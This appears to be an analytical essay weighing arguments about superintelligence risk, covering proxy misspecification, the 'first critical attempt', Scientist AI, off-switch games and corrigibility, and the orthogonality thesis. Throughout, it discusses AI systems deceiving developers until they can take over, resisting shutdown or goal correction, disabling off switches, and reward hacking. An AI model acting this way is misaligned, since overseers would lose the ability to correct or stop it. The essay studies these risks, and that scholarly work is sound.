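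Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The borrower is the same person, but might find only the larger sum worth stealing. Banks do put people in charge of very large sums after watching them handle smaller ones, and most of those people don't steal. But a banker who steals a billion dollars still has to worry about auditors and the police, whereas a superintelligence might not have to worry about anyone.

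### Why the right goal is hard to state

Even if training gave systems exactly the goals that developers rewarded, developers would still have to reward the right thing, which is hard even with good intentions. People care about more things than they can list, and they may notice some of them only when they are gone. Other things are easy to list but hard to measure, so people measure something simpler, called a *proxy*. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and citations for good research. Even people who know everything that matters may not know how much of one thing to give up for another.

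Lawyers and economists face the same problem with contracts. No contract covers every situation, because the parties make mistakes, cannot enforce some terms, and find it costly to think of and write down the rest. When an employment contract leaves something out, a decent employee usually has a fair idea of what the employer would want and is willing to do it.

A common objection to stories like that of King Midas is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know that he didn't want his food turned to gold. Yudkowsky agrees that it would know, but worries that it might not care, since an agent can understand what people want and still pursue something else. So the objection works only if developers can train a system to want to do what people mean.

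### When only one of two goods counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled mathematically what happens when a powerful agent pursues an incomplete goal. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give the agent a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit. Nothing in the agent's goal favours reducing the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

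Neth illustrates the model with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Their total, x + y, is what people care about. Resources limit them to combinations with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

and neither can fall below 0. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so people tell the agent to maximise happiness. The table follows it from a world with 3 of each. The last row shows what it would do if beauty could fall as far as −10.

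| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The agent uses up spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It starts to take resources from beauty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It takes more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty reaches its floor of 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| With the floor at −10 instead | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

At first the agent makes the world better, so anyone judging it by its early results would be pleased. Happiness keeps rising after that, but each gain requires giving up more beauty than the last. Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 10 units of beauty for less than 0.08 units of happiness. Happiness can never exceed about 4.32 in this example, so if beauty had no lower limit, the agent would sacrifice an unlimited amount of it for a tiny gain in happiness.

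Two theorems generalise this. The first is that if the agent's changes settle into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, so that state would not be final.

The second theorem concerns how much value can be lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy can reduce value without limit exactly when, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. When this condition holds, an agent optimising any proxy that omits something will eventually push value down to any given level, however low, if an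 omitted attribute can fall low enough. This is true whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

The qualification "if the floor is low enough" is important. Neth points out that an agent that starts with 2 of each good also ends at 4.25, slightly better than the 4 it began with, because beauty cannot fall far enough to outweigh the gain. He also objects that the compactness condition excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although an incomplete goal can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible world in which it is at its floor is worse than today's. If that holds, an agent that keeps maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now.

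Neth's version is more useful for thinking about existential risk because extinction doesn't require unlimited losses. The amount of breathable air can't fall below zero, but people would die long before it reached zero. Human bodily needs are therefore clear examples of attributes that have to stay above their minimum. Developers would be unlikely to forget to mention air, but they would also have to mention everything else people depend on, or find a way to protect what they left out.

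The model still leaves out a lot. An anonymous reviewer cited in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) was concerned about how far the results apply to real systems. The theorems cover what happens in the long run, not how soon the harm begins. They also assume an agent that never stops optimising, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems will be like that. The attributes in the model affect each other only by competing for resources, but in the real world they can also depend on each other. For example, an agent that had to keep people healthy would have a reason to leave them enough air to breathe.

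A proxy can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that mistakenly gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn much again. If it stays at the intermediate step, it collects M/20 on average, which is better over time than going for the goal. The best policy under this proxy is therefore never to reach the goal, much as a miser hoards money instead of spending it. The error in the reward is small, but a good enough optimiser will find it and base its whole policy on it.

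### Changing the goal along the way

Careful people wouldn't give a superintelligence one fixed goal and leave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first requires the agent to keep every attribute that the proxy omits exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large number of things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. In the happiness example, people could switch the agent to beauty once happiness had risen enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep improving the world this way under several conditions. They must know which attributes matter most, relative to their cost, at each moment. The agent must not waste resources, since a wasteful one could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would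 be to turn it off at once. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere when they change its goal.

Neth objects that people who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest method of letting the system work until things seem to be getting worse, then switching it off and looking for a better goal. This may not reach the best outcome, but it only requires people to notice whether things are getting better or worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several of the other researchers who have considered limiting how hard a system optimises.

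Careful people would try all of these methods, which might well be enough for most AI systems. But nearly all of them require that people have time to react and that the system accepts correction. A superintelligence could act much faster than people can react. It might also resist correction. For example, an agent that wants to maximise happiness has a reason to stop people from making it care about beauty as well, because it would then produce less happiness. (A later section examines how general that reason is.) A weak system can do little to stop them, but a superintelligence might be able to keep its goal permanently.

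### The first critical attempt

The *first critical attempt* is the first time people rely on a system that could take control if it were misaligned. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties it to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People would never make a critical attempt if they never let AI systems become that powerful, or if they kept enough power to stop them.

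How the attempt fails also matters. If a system secretly sought control and got it, people would have no chance to try again. They could survive and learn from a system that only exploits flaws in its scoring or does something useless in an unfamiliar situation, though it might cause a lot of damage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay suggests that the disagreement may depend on how likely the first kind of failure is.

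Earlier successes are weaker evidence than usual that this attempt will go well. Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over in order to see what it does, so earlier successes came without the one condition that matters. Bostrom also worries that a system that plans ahead and wants something its developers don't would have a reason to behave well until it could take over. A well-meaning system would behave the same way in tests, so the tests couldn't distinguish the two. A long record of good behaviour would help only if a badly motivated system would probably have slipped up by then.

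The third reason is that some problems may not exist until a system is very capable. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that one problem that appears late is a system deliberately deceiving its developers. If people know nothing else about the order in which problems arise, he says, they should guess that deception comes somewhere in the middle, so about half of the problems would first appear after it. He admits this is a guess, and it depends heavily on people knowing nothing else about the order. Researchers who had reason to think that deception comes especially late would expect few new problems after it.

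People could try to produce the problems expected in later, more powerful systems by testing weaker ones first. Yudkowsky thinks this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked in the more powerful systems. He doubts they would manage all three. Careful people would do better than a company in a hurry, but foreseeing dangers that nobody has seen depends as much on the limits of human ability as on care.

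Critics say this reasoning makes the theory too hard to disprove. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Mechanize's own critics say its work will destroy the world. Adam Becker, reviewing the book in *The Atlantic*, found no evidence-based scientific case in it, and Gary Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things are worrying, but much less so than the book suggests. If bad behaviour by today's systems counts as a warning and good behaviour counts for little, it's fair to ask what would count against the theory.

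Researchers can't test the step from Before to After, but they can partly address this problem by testing smaller steps. They could train a system under close supervision with few powers, then give it more powers and less supervision, and see whether it still behaves well. If it repeatedly did so over larger and larger steps, the pessimists should become less confident, while frequent failures should make everyone else worry more. The final step would remain untested however many of these tests they ran, but that is a reason to be uncertain about how it will go, not nearly certain that it will go badly.

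### Learning from each generation

The usual reply to this argument is that people will have had a lot of practice before the first critical attempt at alignment. In his response to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get that attempt right, but disagreed that they can't learn anything from earlier experiments and failures. If capability grows gradually, each generation of systems will be only somewhat stronger than the last, and what people learn from one should mostly apply to the next.

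Another researcher, Sam Marks, added that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to catch them and try something else. Neth notes some evidence that current language models already resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. A system with only a small chance of taking over might even make the attempt if it expected stronger rivals later. Such an attempt would be alarming, but people could survive it and take it as a warning.

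Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how developers could build this kind of learning into their work. While training a system, they audit it with many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. They can retry many times before the system is finished, but they only do so when an audit finds something. If none of the methods can detect a misalignment, the developers will see a clean result and move on to the next stage.

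Yudkowsky answers in the 2026 essay that he never denied people could learn from weaker systems, and that what matters is whether they learn enough. He points to the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 and lost contact with 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics essentially perfectly, and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. The gradual journey didn't help, because nobody could see the vapour building up.

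The Mars Observer and the skin of the Aloha aircraft both passed serious tests, but those tests differed from real conditions in ways nobody knew were important. NASA could build another probe, but humanity might not survive a similar failure with superintelligence to try again.

Yudkowsky's other examples are less clear-cut. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio, so engineers could correct mistakes after it had reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a mechanism for correcting errors can itself fail, leaving no way to fix it. This seems right, and it applies to any plan that depends on switching off or retraining a superintelligence. But as one commenter observed, more careful checking on Earth could have caught the mistake,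 in which case the loss was due to a fault. The lander had also worked for six years before the update.

He also discusses the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 after studying the First World War. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. Although the German units arrived one after another, France had no time to extend the line as they came. But the French command had ignored war games that suggested such an attack might work, so a more careful France might have been ready. Germany also had only one chance to get its invasion right, and it succeeded. Having one attempt makes a task harder, but people sometimes succeed anyway.

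These cases show that experience and gradual change can fail to prevent a disaster, but not how often this would happen with superintelligence. Several readers of the essay made this objection, and the main disagreement seems to be over how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of systems that could overpower humanity. Christiano expects a good deal to carry over. Yudkowsky expects the jump to superintelligence to change far more than the jump from a NASA test chamber to space, because researchers understand the inside of an AI system much less well than NASA understood space. He is right about the present state of knowledge, but careful people could wait until they understood more.

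Careful people could also choose when to stop and learn. One commenter proposed pausing at roughly human-level AI, where a serious mistake might create something like a new criminal organisation but wouldn't end humanity. Careful people would agree to this, but they might misjudge which mistakes they could survive.

### What unlimited retries would change

Yudkowsky thinks that aligning a superintelligence is possible, and writes in the MIRI essay that human science could overcome every difficulty on his list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. He compares this to a change in neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated mathematical function at each step, until researchers found that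 a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. Earlier researchers could easily have used the simple function, but they didn't know it would work.

He would accept a system that could perform some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks even this is far beyond what current methods can achieve.

Yudkowsky attributes the danger largely to a human limit, that people need failures to learn from, but he also blames human faults. According to the MIRI essay, if one company gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it within two years, and some of the people in charge of large AI projects openly despise talk of safety. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book, recalls an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".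 *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same mixture of limits and faults among experts who expect extinction or permanent disempowerment. It describes their core view as that the world isn't on track to develop methods of control before it develops superintelligence. The world might be on track if it developed superintelligence more slowly or worked harder on control.

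If nobody were racing, a careful humanity could take as long as it liked, but it would still have only one first critical attempt. Yudkowsky says in passing that having a single attempt, even with unlimited time, would be an enormous threat to humanity by historical standards. He says the same of having unlimited retries under a deadline, and he believes the world faces both a single attempt and a deadline.

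The danger to a careful humanity depends on this claim, but he offers less support for it than for the claim that the present world is in danger. Time helps even people who can't retry the final step. They could spend a century developing theory, learning to read the weights, and studying failures in systems too weak to do much harm. They might then understand superintelligence about as well as NASA understood the journey to Mars. NASA lost the Mars Observer, but it also landed Viking 1. If careful people's chances were like those of an interplanetary probe, the risk would be much lower than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book implies, though nobody would call the attempt safe.

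## The case that the danger depends on how the system is designed

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems that pursue goals. A system without goals would have nothing to gain by deceiving its developers and no reason to resist when they changed it. Some AI researchers therefore think that a superintelligence could be very dangerous or fairly safe depending on its design. If they are right, people who were careful would face only the risk of the safest design they could get to work.

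Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would let a system pursue people's interests but keep it uncertain about what those interests are.

### A system that only predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three properties that come in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control and do great harm, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters.

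Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only answer questions with probabilities. One part, the world model, would generate possible explanations of the data and give more weight to those that are short and fit well. The other, the inference machine, would answer questions by averaging over these explanations. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one implies that a new drug is toxic. An ordinary neural network might confidently settle on either one, while Scientist AI would report a substantial chance that the drug is toxic.

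Today's language models start by learning to continue text that people wrote, and they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. Scientist AI would be trained on data that records only that somebody wrote a given sentence, and it would have to estimate separately whether the sentence was true. It could then learn that frightened politicians often lie, without learning to lie itself.

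Developers also often reward systems for the effects of their answers, such as a user's approval, which favours answers that influence people. They would instead train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never adjust it based on the effects of its answers. It would keep no memory between questions, so it would have nowhere to store a long-term plan.

A prediction can still change what it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that a candidate will win, voters may abandon her rival and make the forecast come true. The opposite forecast might have come true in the same way, so accuracy alone wouldn't determine which one to give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The forecast then doesn't depend on its own effects, but it is less useful to people who do see it.

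### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Training might produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. In a follow-up, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is unlikely. A predictor that brought about a complicated disaster would have to underestimate the danger in many answers, and its errors would have to fit together. Few predictors would do that by chance, and nothing in the training would reward it. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

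probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. To use invented figures, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise that share a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem doesn't establish how large C and R are. C would be large if training happened to favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate harmless ones.

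The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An honest predictor that had never seen evidence of some hazard might predict that a deadly experiment would be safe, much as Boeing's engineers had good reason to trust the skin of the Aloha aircraft. Careful people could make such mistakes less common by gathering more data, but they couldn't rule them out.

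No one has a finished Scientist AI either. The 2026 paper sets requirements for sorting facts from assertions but doesn't provide a completed algorithm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried their methods for generating explanations only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small neural network, and had not yet shown how to scale them up. A careful humanity could wait for that research, though a company in a hurry might not.

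### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could easily undo the design by turning the predictor into an agent. She asks it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, takes that action, reports what happened, and asks again. A simple program could run this loop without her. Bengio and colleagues accept that users might build an agent this way, on purpose or by accident. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm, and withholding the answer if the probability is too high. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international treaties.

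This objection rests mostly on faults that result from users' deliberate choices. Someone who builds an agent to make a weapon is malicious, and a company that removes the harm check to save money is reckless. Careful people would rarely do either.

People might still build an agent inadvertently. A medical team might ask the predictor for the best next experiment, run it, report the results and ask again. Every request is sensible and nobody has decided to build an agent, but the team and the predictor now form a system that pursues a goal. The team can refuse any suggestion, though that helps only if it can recognise a bad one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans with a high chance of success could recreate the dangers of a system that maximises rewards. For instance, a plan to cure a disease might be more likely to succeed if it included stopping people from interrupting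 it.

The team would have a great advantage over people dealing with a deceptive agent, since it could ask what else the plan would do and get an honest answer. But it would have to ask about the right things, and this part of the objection rests on the fact that people can't list everything they care about.

Another objection is that agents are more useful than predictors. A predictor only responds to questions, while an agent could notice a fault in a power grid and repair it without being asked. Competition pushes companies and governments towards agents, which is partly a failure to cooperate. But wanting useful machines isn't a mistake, and even careful people would want agents that could help cure diseases sooner.

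Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor could do much of the valuable work, including proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. They hope that getting many of the benefits safely would make it easier for people to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems. People who build agents anyway could use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks any action too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar role for it. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and the surrounding system would add independent checks and operational controls.

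This makes the design more useful by putting an agent back into it. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Careful people could insist on such a guard. They could also keep their agents narrow, so that one that drives a car knows and can do little else. Narrow agents would provide fewer benefits but would be safer than the all-purpose agents in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

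### A system that is unsure what people want

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell objects that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

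His solution is to give a system the goal of doing what is best for people by their own standards, without specifying exactly what that is. The system would treat what people say and do as evidence about it. If someone reached for the off switch, for instance, the system would infer that it was probably about to do something that person didn't want.

This would avoid the problem that an agent that maximises happiness has a reason to stop people from making it care about beauty too. People could correct the system without replacing its goal. They would only have to give it information that changes its estimate of what they want, which it would have a reason to welcome.

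### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when such a system would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot wants the best result for a person but doesn't know whether an action it is considering would be good or bad for her. It can act at once and bypass her control, for instance by disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off.

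Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that she makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead unless she errs, and a bad one goes ahead only if she errs. On average, the robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)
- switching itself off: 0

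When p is at least 0.5, waiting is as good as acting, or better, only if e is at most 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for someone who never errs | Wait for someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the robot would wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
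| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is always worth the robot's while to let a person who never errs decide whether to switch it off, whatever the robot believes about the value of its planned action. The proof depends on her choice carrying information about whether the action is good. Lightning might also turn the robot off, but it would do so whether the action was good or bad, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it.

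People make mistakes, and sometimes a machine should take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

The last column of the table is worrying for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence this way. As the system learned more about what people want, it would become more confident and tolerate fewer human errors. Careful people would still make a few errors, especially when judging plans they barely understood. The off switch might therefore work well while the system knew little about what people want, then stop working once it had learned a lot.

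Whether the robot should wait also depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad action has a value of −1,000 instead of −10. At 99% confidence, acting is worth −0.1 on average, while waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time is worth about 7.9. A robot that correctly estimated how bad the outcome could be would wait. So a system may not be much of a threat if its confidence is justified and its estimate of the stakes is correct, and the greater danger is that it is wrong about one or the other.

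Designers could try to make a system less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the system more willing to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game has no other way to learn what the person wants. If it did, it might disable the switch, learn what the person wants, and then decide.

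The game also makes simple assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called some of the original assumptions typically unrealistic, and worked out what the robot would do for any pattern of beliefs and human error.

### When the model of human preferences is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a system with a mistake in its model of what people value. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game. In his main example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 or +54.

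The faulty system listens to her to learn which preferences she has, but it takes the risky action whatever she says, because it calculates that this action is better either way. In 5% of cases she loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, she would have been better off without the system.

Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores the instruction to shut down for the same reason. Carey then considered a system whose code forces it to shut down on command. The person could now be better off, but if the faulty system had a way to avoid the situation in which she could give the command, it would do so.

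Rewarding the system for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a system with no fault switches itself off. If the reward exactly makes up for what the system loses by shutting down, it has no preference either way, so it would dismantle the switch if it had even a trivial use for the parts. Carey recommended a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for people to verify, that would work despite mistakes elsewhere in the system. He thought this looked feasible, but the rest of the system would need to have no incentive to remove the module.

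A misplaced sign counts as a mistake because an ordinary check should catch it. But careful people could run into the same problem. To be sure that a system would defer whenever it should, they would have to make it uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning about every possible world and set of values is far beyond any practical computer, so they would need shortcuts, and they might not foresee when those shortcuts would fail.

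*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also identifies a limit on how much human rationality can help. If the same action is best under two different goals, a system that observes a perfectly rational person taking it may not be able to determine with certainty which goal she has. For example, someone who boils water may want tea or coffee. Careful people could give the system more evidence, but they would have to realise which of their goals it might confuse.

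### When the system knows things that people don't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a user asks an AI system to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows whether it has legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following amounts to her.

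| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits for permission, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is then 1. If the system instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because she can infer from the wait that the code is modern and avoid the crash, which is worth −5. The best policy therefore has the system bypass the off switch half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and their goals are identical.

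Giving people more information doesn't always make the system defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI system always defers to the user if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, then under the best policy, the system acts without asking her when the code is one of the two types. Her average result still improves, from 1 to about 1.33.

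If the AI system could tell her everything it had observed, always waiting would again be an optimal policy. More limited communication might make the system wait less. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which giving the system just one more possible message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

A superintelligence would probably know a great deal that people didn't, and they couldn't take it all in even if it explained everything. Better conduct wouldn't remove that limit. But the results don't show that the system would do harm. In these games it avoids the switch only when that is better for the user on average, as the game measures it. Garber and colleagues caution that such a measure may leave out some of what people care about, and they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. A benevolent system that disabled its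 switch would also look much like a hostile one, which is a problem for people trying to stay in control.

### Building in a willingness to shut down

Researchers have also tried more direct ways to make systems accept shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of values that would guarantee that a system accepts shutdown in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates, shuts down on request, and neither prevents nor provokes the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that uncertainty isn't enough, and that safety also requires preferences that leave some options unranked and values that put some things above any amount of others.

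It isn't obvious that a system should always shut down when somebody tells it to, as the toddler in the car shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. It also drops an earlier requirement that a system must never cause people to shut it down, because people might want a system to encourage them to shut it down if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

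Most of these results assume that someone has written the values down mathematically, which developers can't yet do for a neural network. Russell's proposal gives developers a better goal to aim for than a fixed list of human wishes, but they would still have to instil it through training, and a system that had learned a slightly different goal might ask permission in the same way. Careful people would have decades to work on this, but they would need some way to tell which of the two systems they had built.

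## Whether high intelligence brings dangerous goals or good ones

Mistakes in training would matter much less if a superintelligence could work out for itself what was right and then did it. Melanie Mitchell takes a similar view, doubting that a superintelligence would be indifferent to human values. Many people who worry about superintelligence think that no amount of intelligence guarantees good goals, and some add that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to seek power. If they are right, humanity might not survive even one mistake in training.

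### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which claims that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no restriction in principle on what its final goal could be. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.) The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and so turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The thesis has a few exceptions. For instance, an agent whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the thesis with chess computers, which can differ in skill while all having the same goal.

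The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence by itself wouldn't rule out a paperclip maximiser. It doesn't show that anyone will build one, or how likely that is, and it would still be true if 99% of the superintelligences that people might actually build were kind.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways in which intelligence might lead to kindness. A system might find kindness useful, have a kind disposition that lasts, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately design for it. Usefulness is the easiest to doubt, since a superintelligence might stop needing people.

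### Could anything so clever be so single-minded?

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, something like a human mind but much better at everything. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding the means to a given end. Both claims may be true, but an argument that switches between the two meanings is invalid.

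They ask what happens if both claims are about general intelligence. People can ask whether what they are doing is worthwhile. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that this was a strange way to spend a life. A mind that greatly exceeded ours in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, so it is hard to see why it would go on making paperclips.

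The alternative is that both claims are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go far better than any person already have plenty of it within the game, and they are no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version that has become dangerous. It must have realised that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this combination arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can think about banks and off switches would be unable to think about whether its goal is a good one.

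They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligence is an existential risk. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage "if designed or used badly", which is close to the view of the critics who blame people.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a superintelligence to be bad at moral reasoning. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and give perfect answers to questions about what people ought to do. It could also be able to reconsider its goal. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will reconsider that goal only if doing so leads to more paperclips, which it normally wouldn't. The improved Go program could likewise understand that some things matter more to people than Go, and this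 wouldn't affect what it did.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because the dangerous program doesn't have a gap in its understanding.

Müller and Cannon anticipated a reply like this and asked whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. The second question seems irrelevant here, because a paperclip maximiser is highly motivated, though not by morality. Their stronger point is that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals. If people can do this, a defender of the orthogonality thesis has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't.

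Dung offers two explanations. One is that people's true final goals may be their basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. I find this unconvincing, since hunger strikers put a principle above eating. The better explanation is that machines may get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Developers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Some programs that play video games have learned to go in circles forever because this brings more reward than playing the game as intended, and their great skill doesn't lead them to stop.

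This evidence is suggestive but limited. A program can't learn from a video game what its designers wanted, whereas a system that could act effectively in the whole world would have to know a great deal about people. Dung leaves open whether developers could train such broad abilities with just any reward. If only some rewards would work, having those abilities would somewhat limit which goals a system could have.

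The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. One of his reasons is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a system would usually acquire moral abilities as it became highly intelligent, and removing them might damage its other abilities. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. But the evidence in both cases comes from humans, almost all of whom have some capacity for sympathy to begin with. Intelligence may help people act on feelings that a machine would not have.

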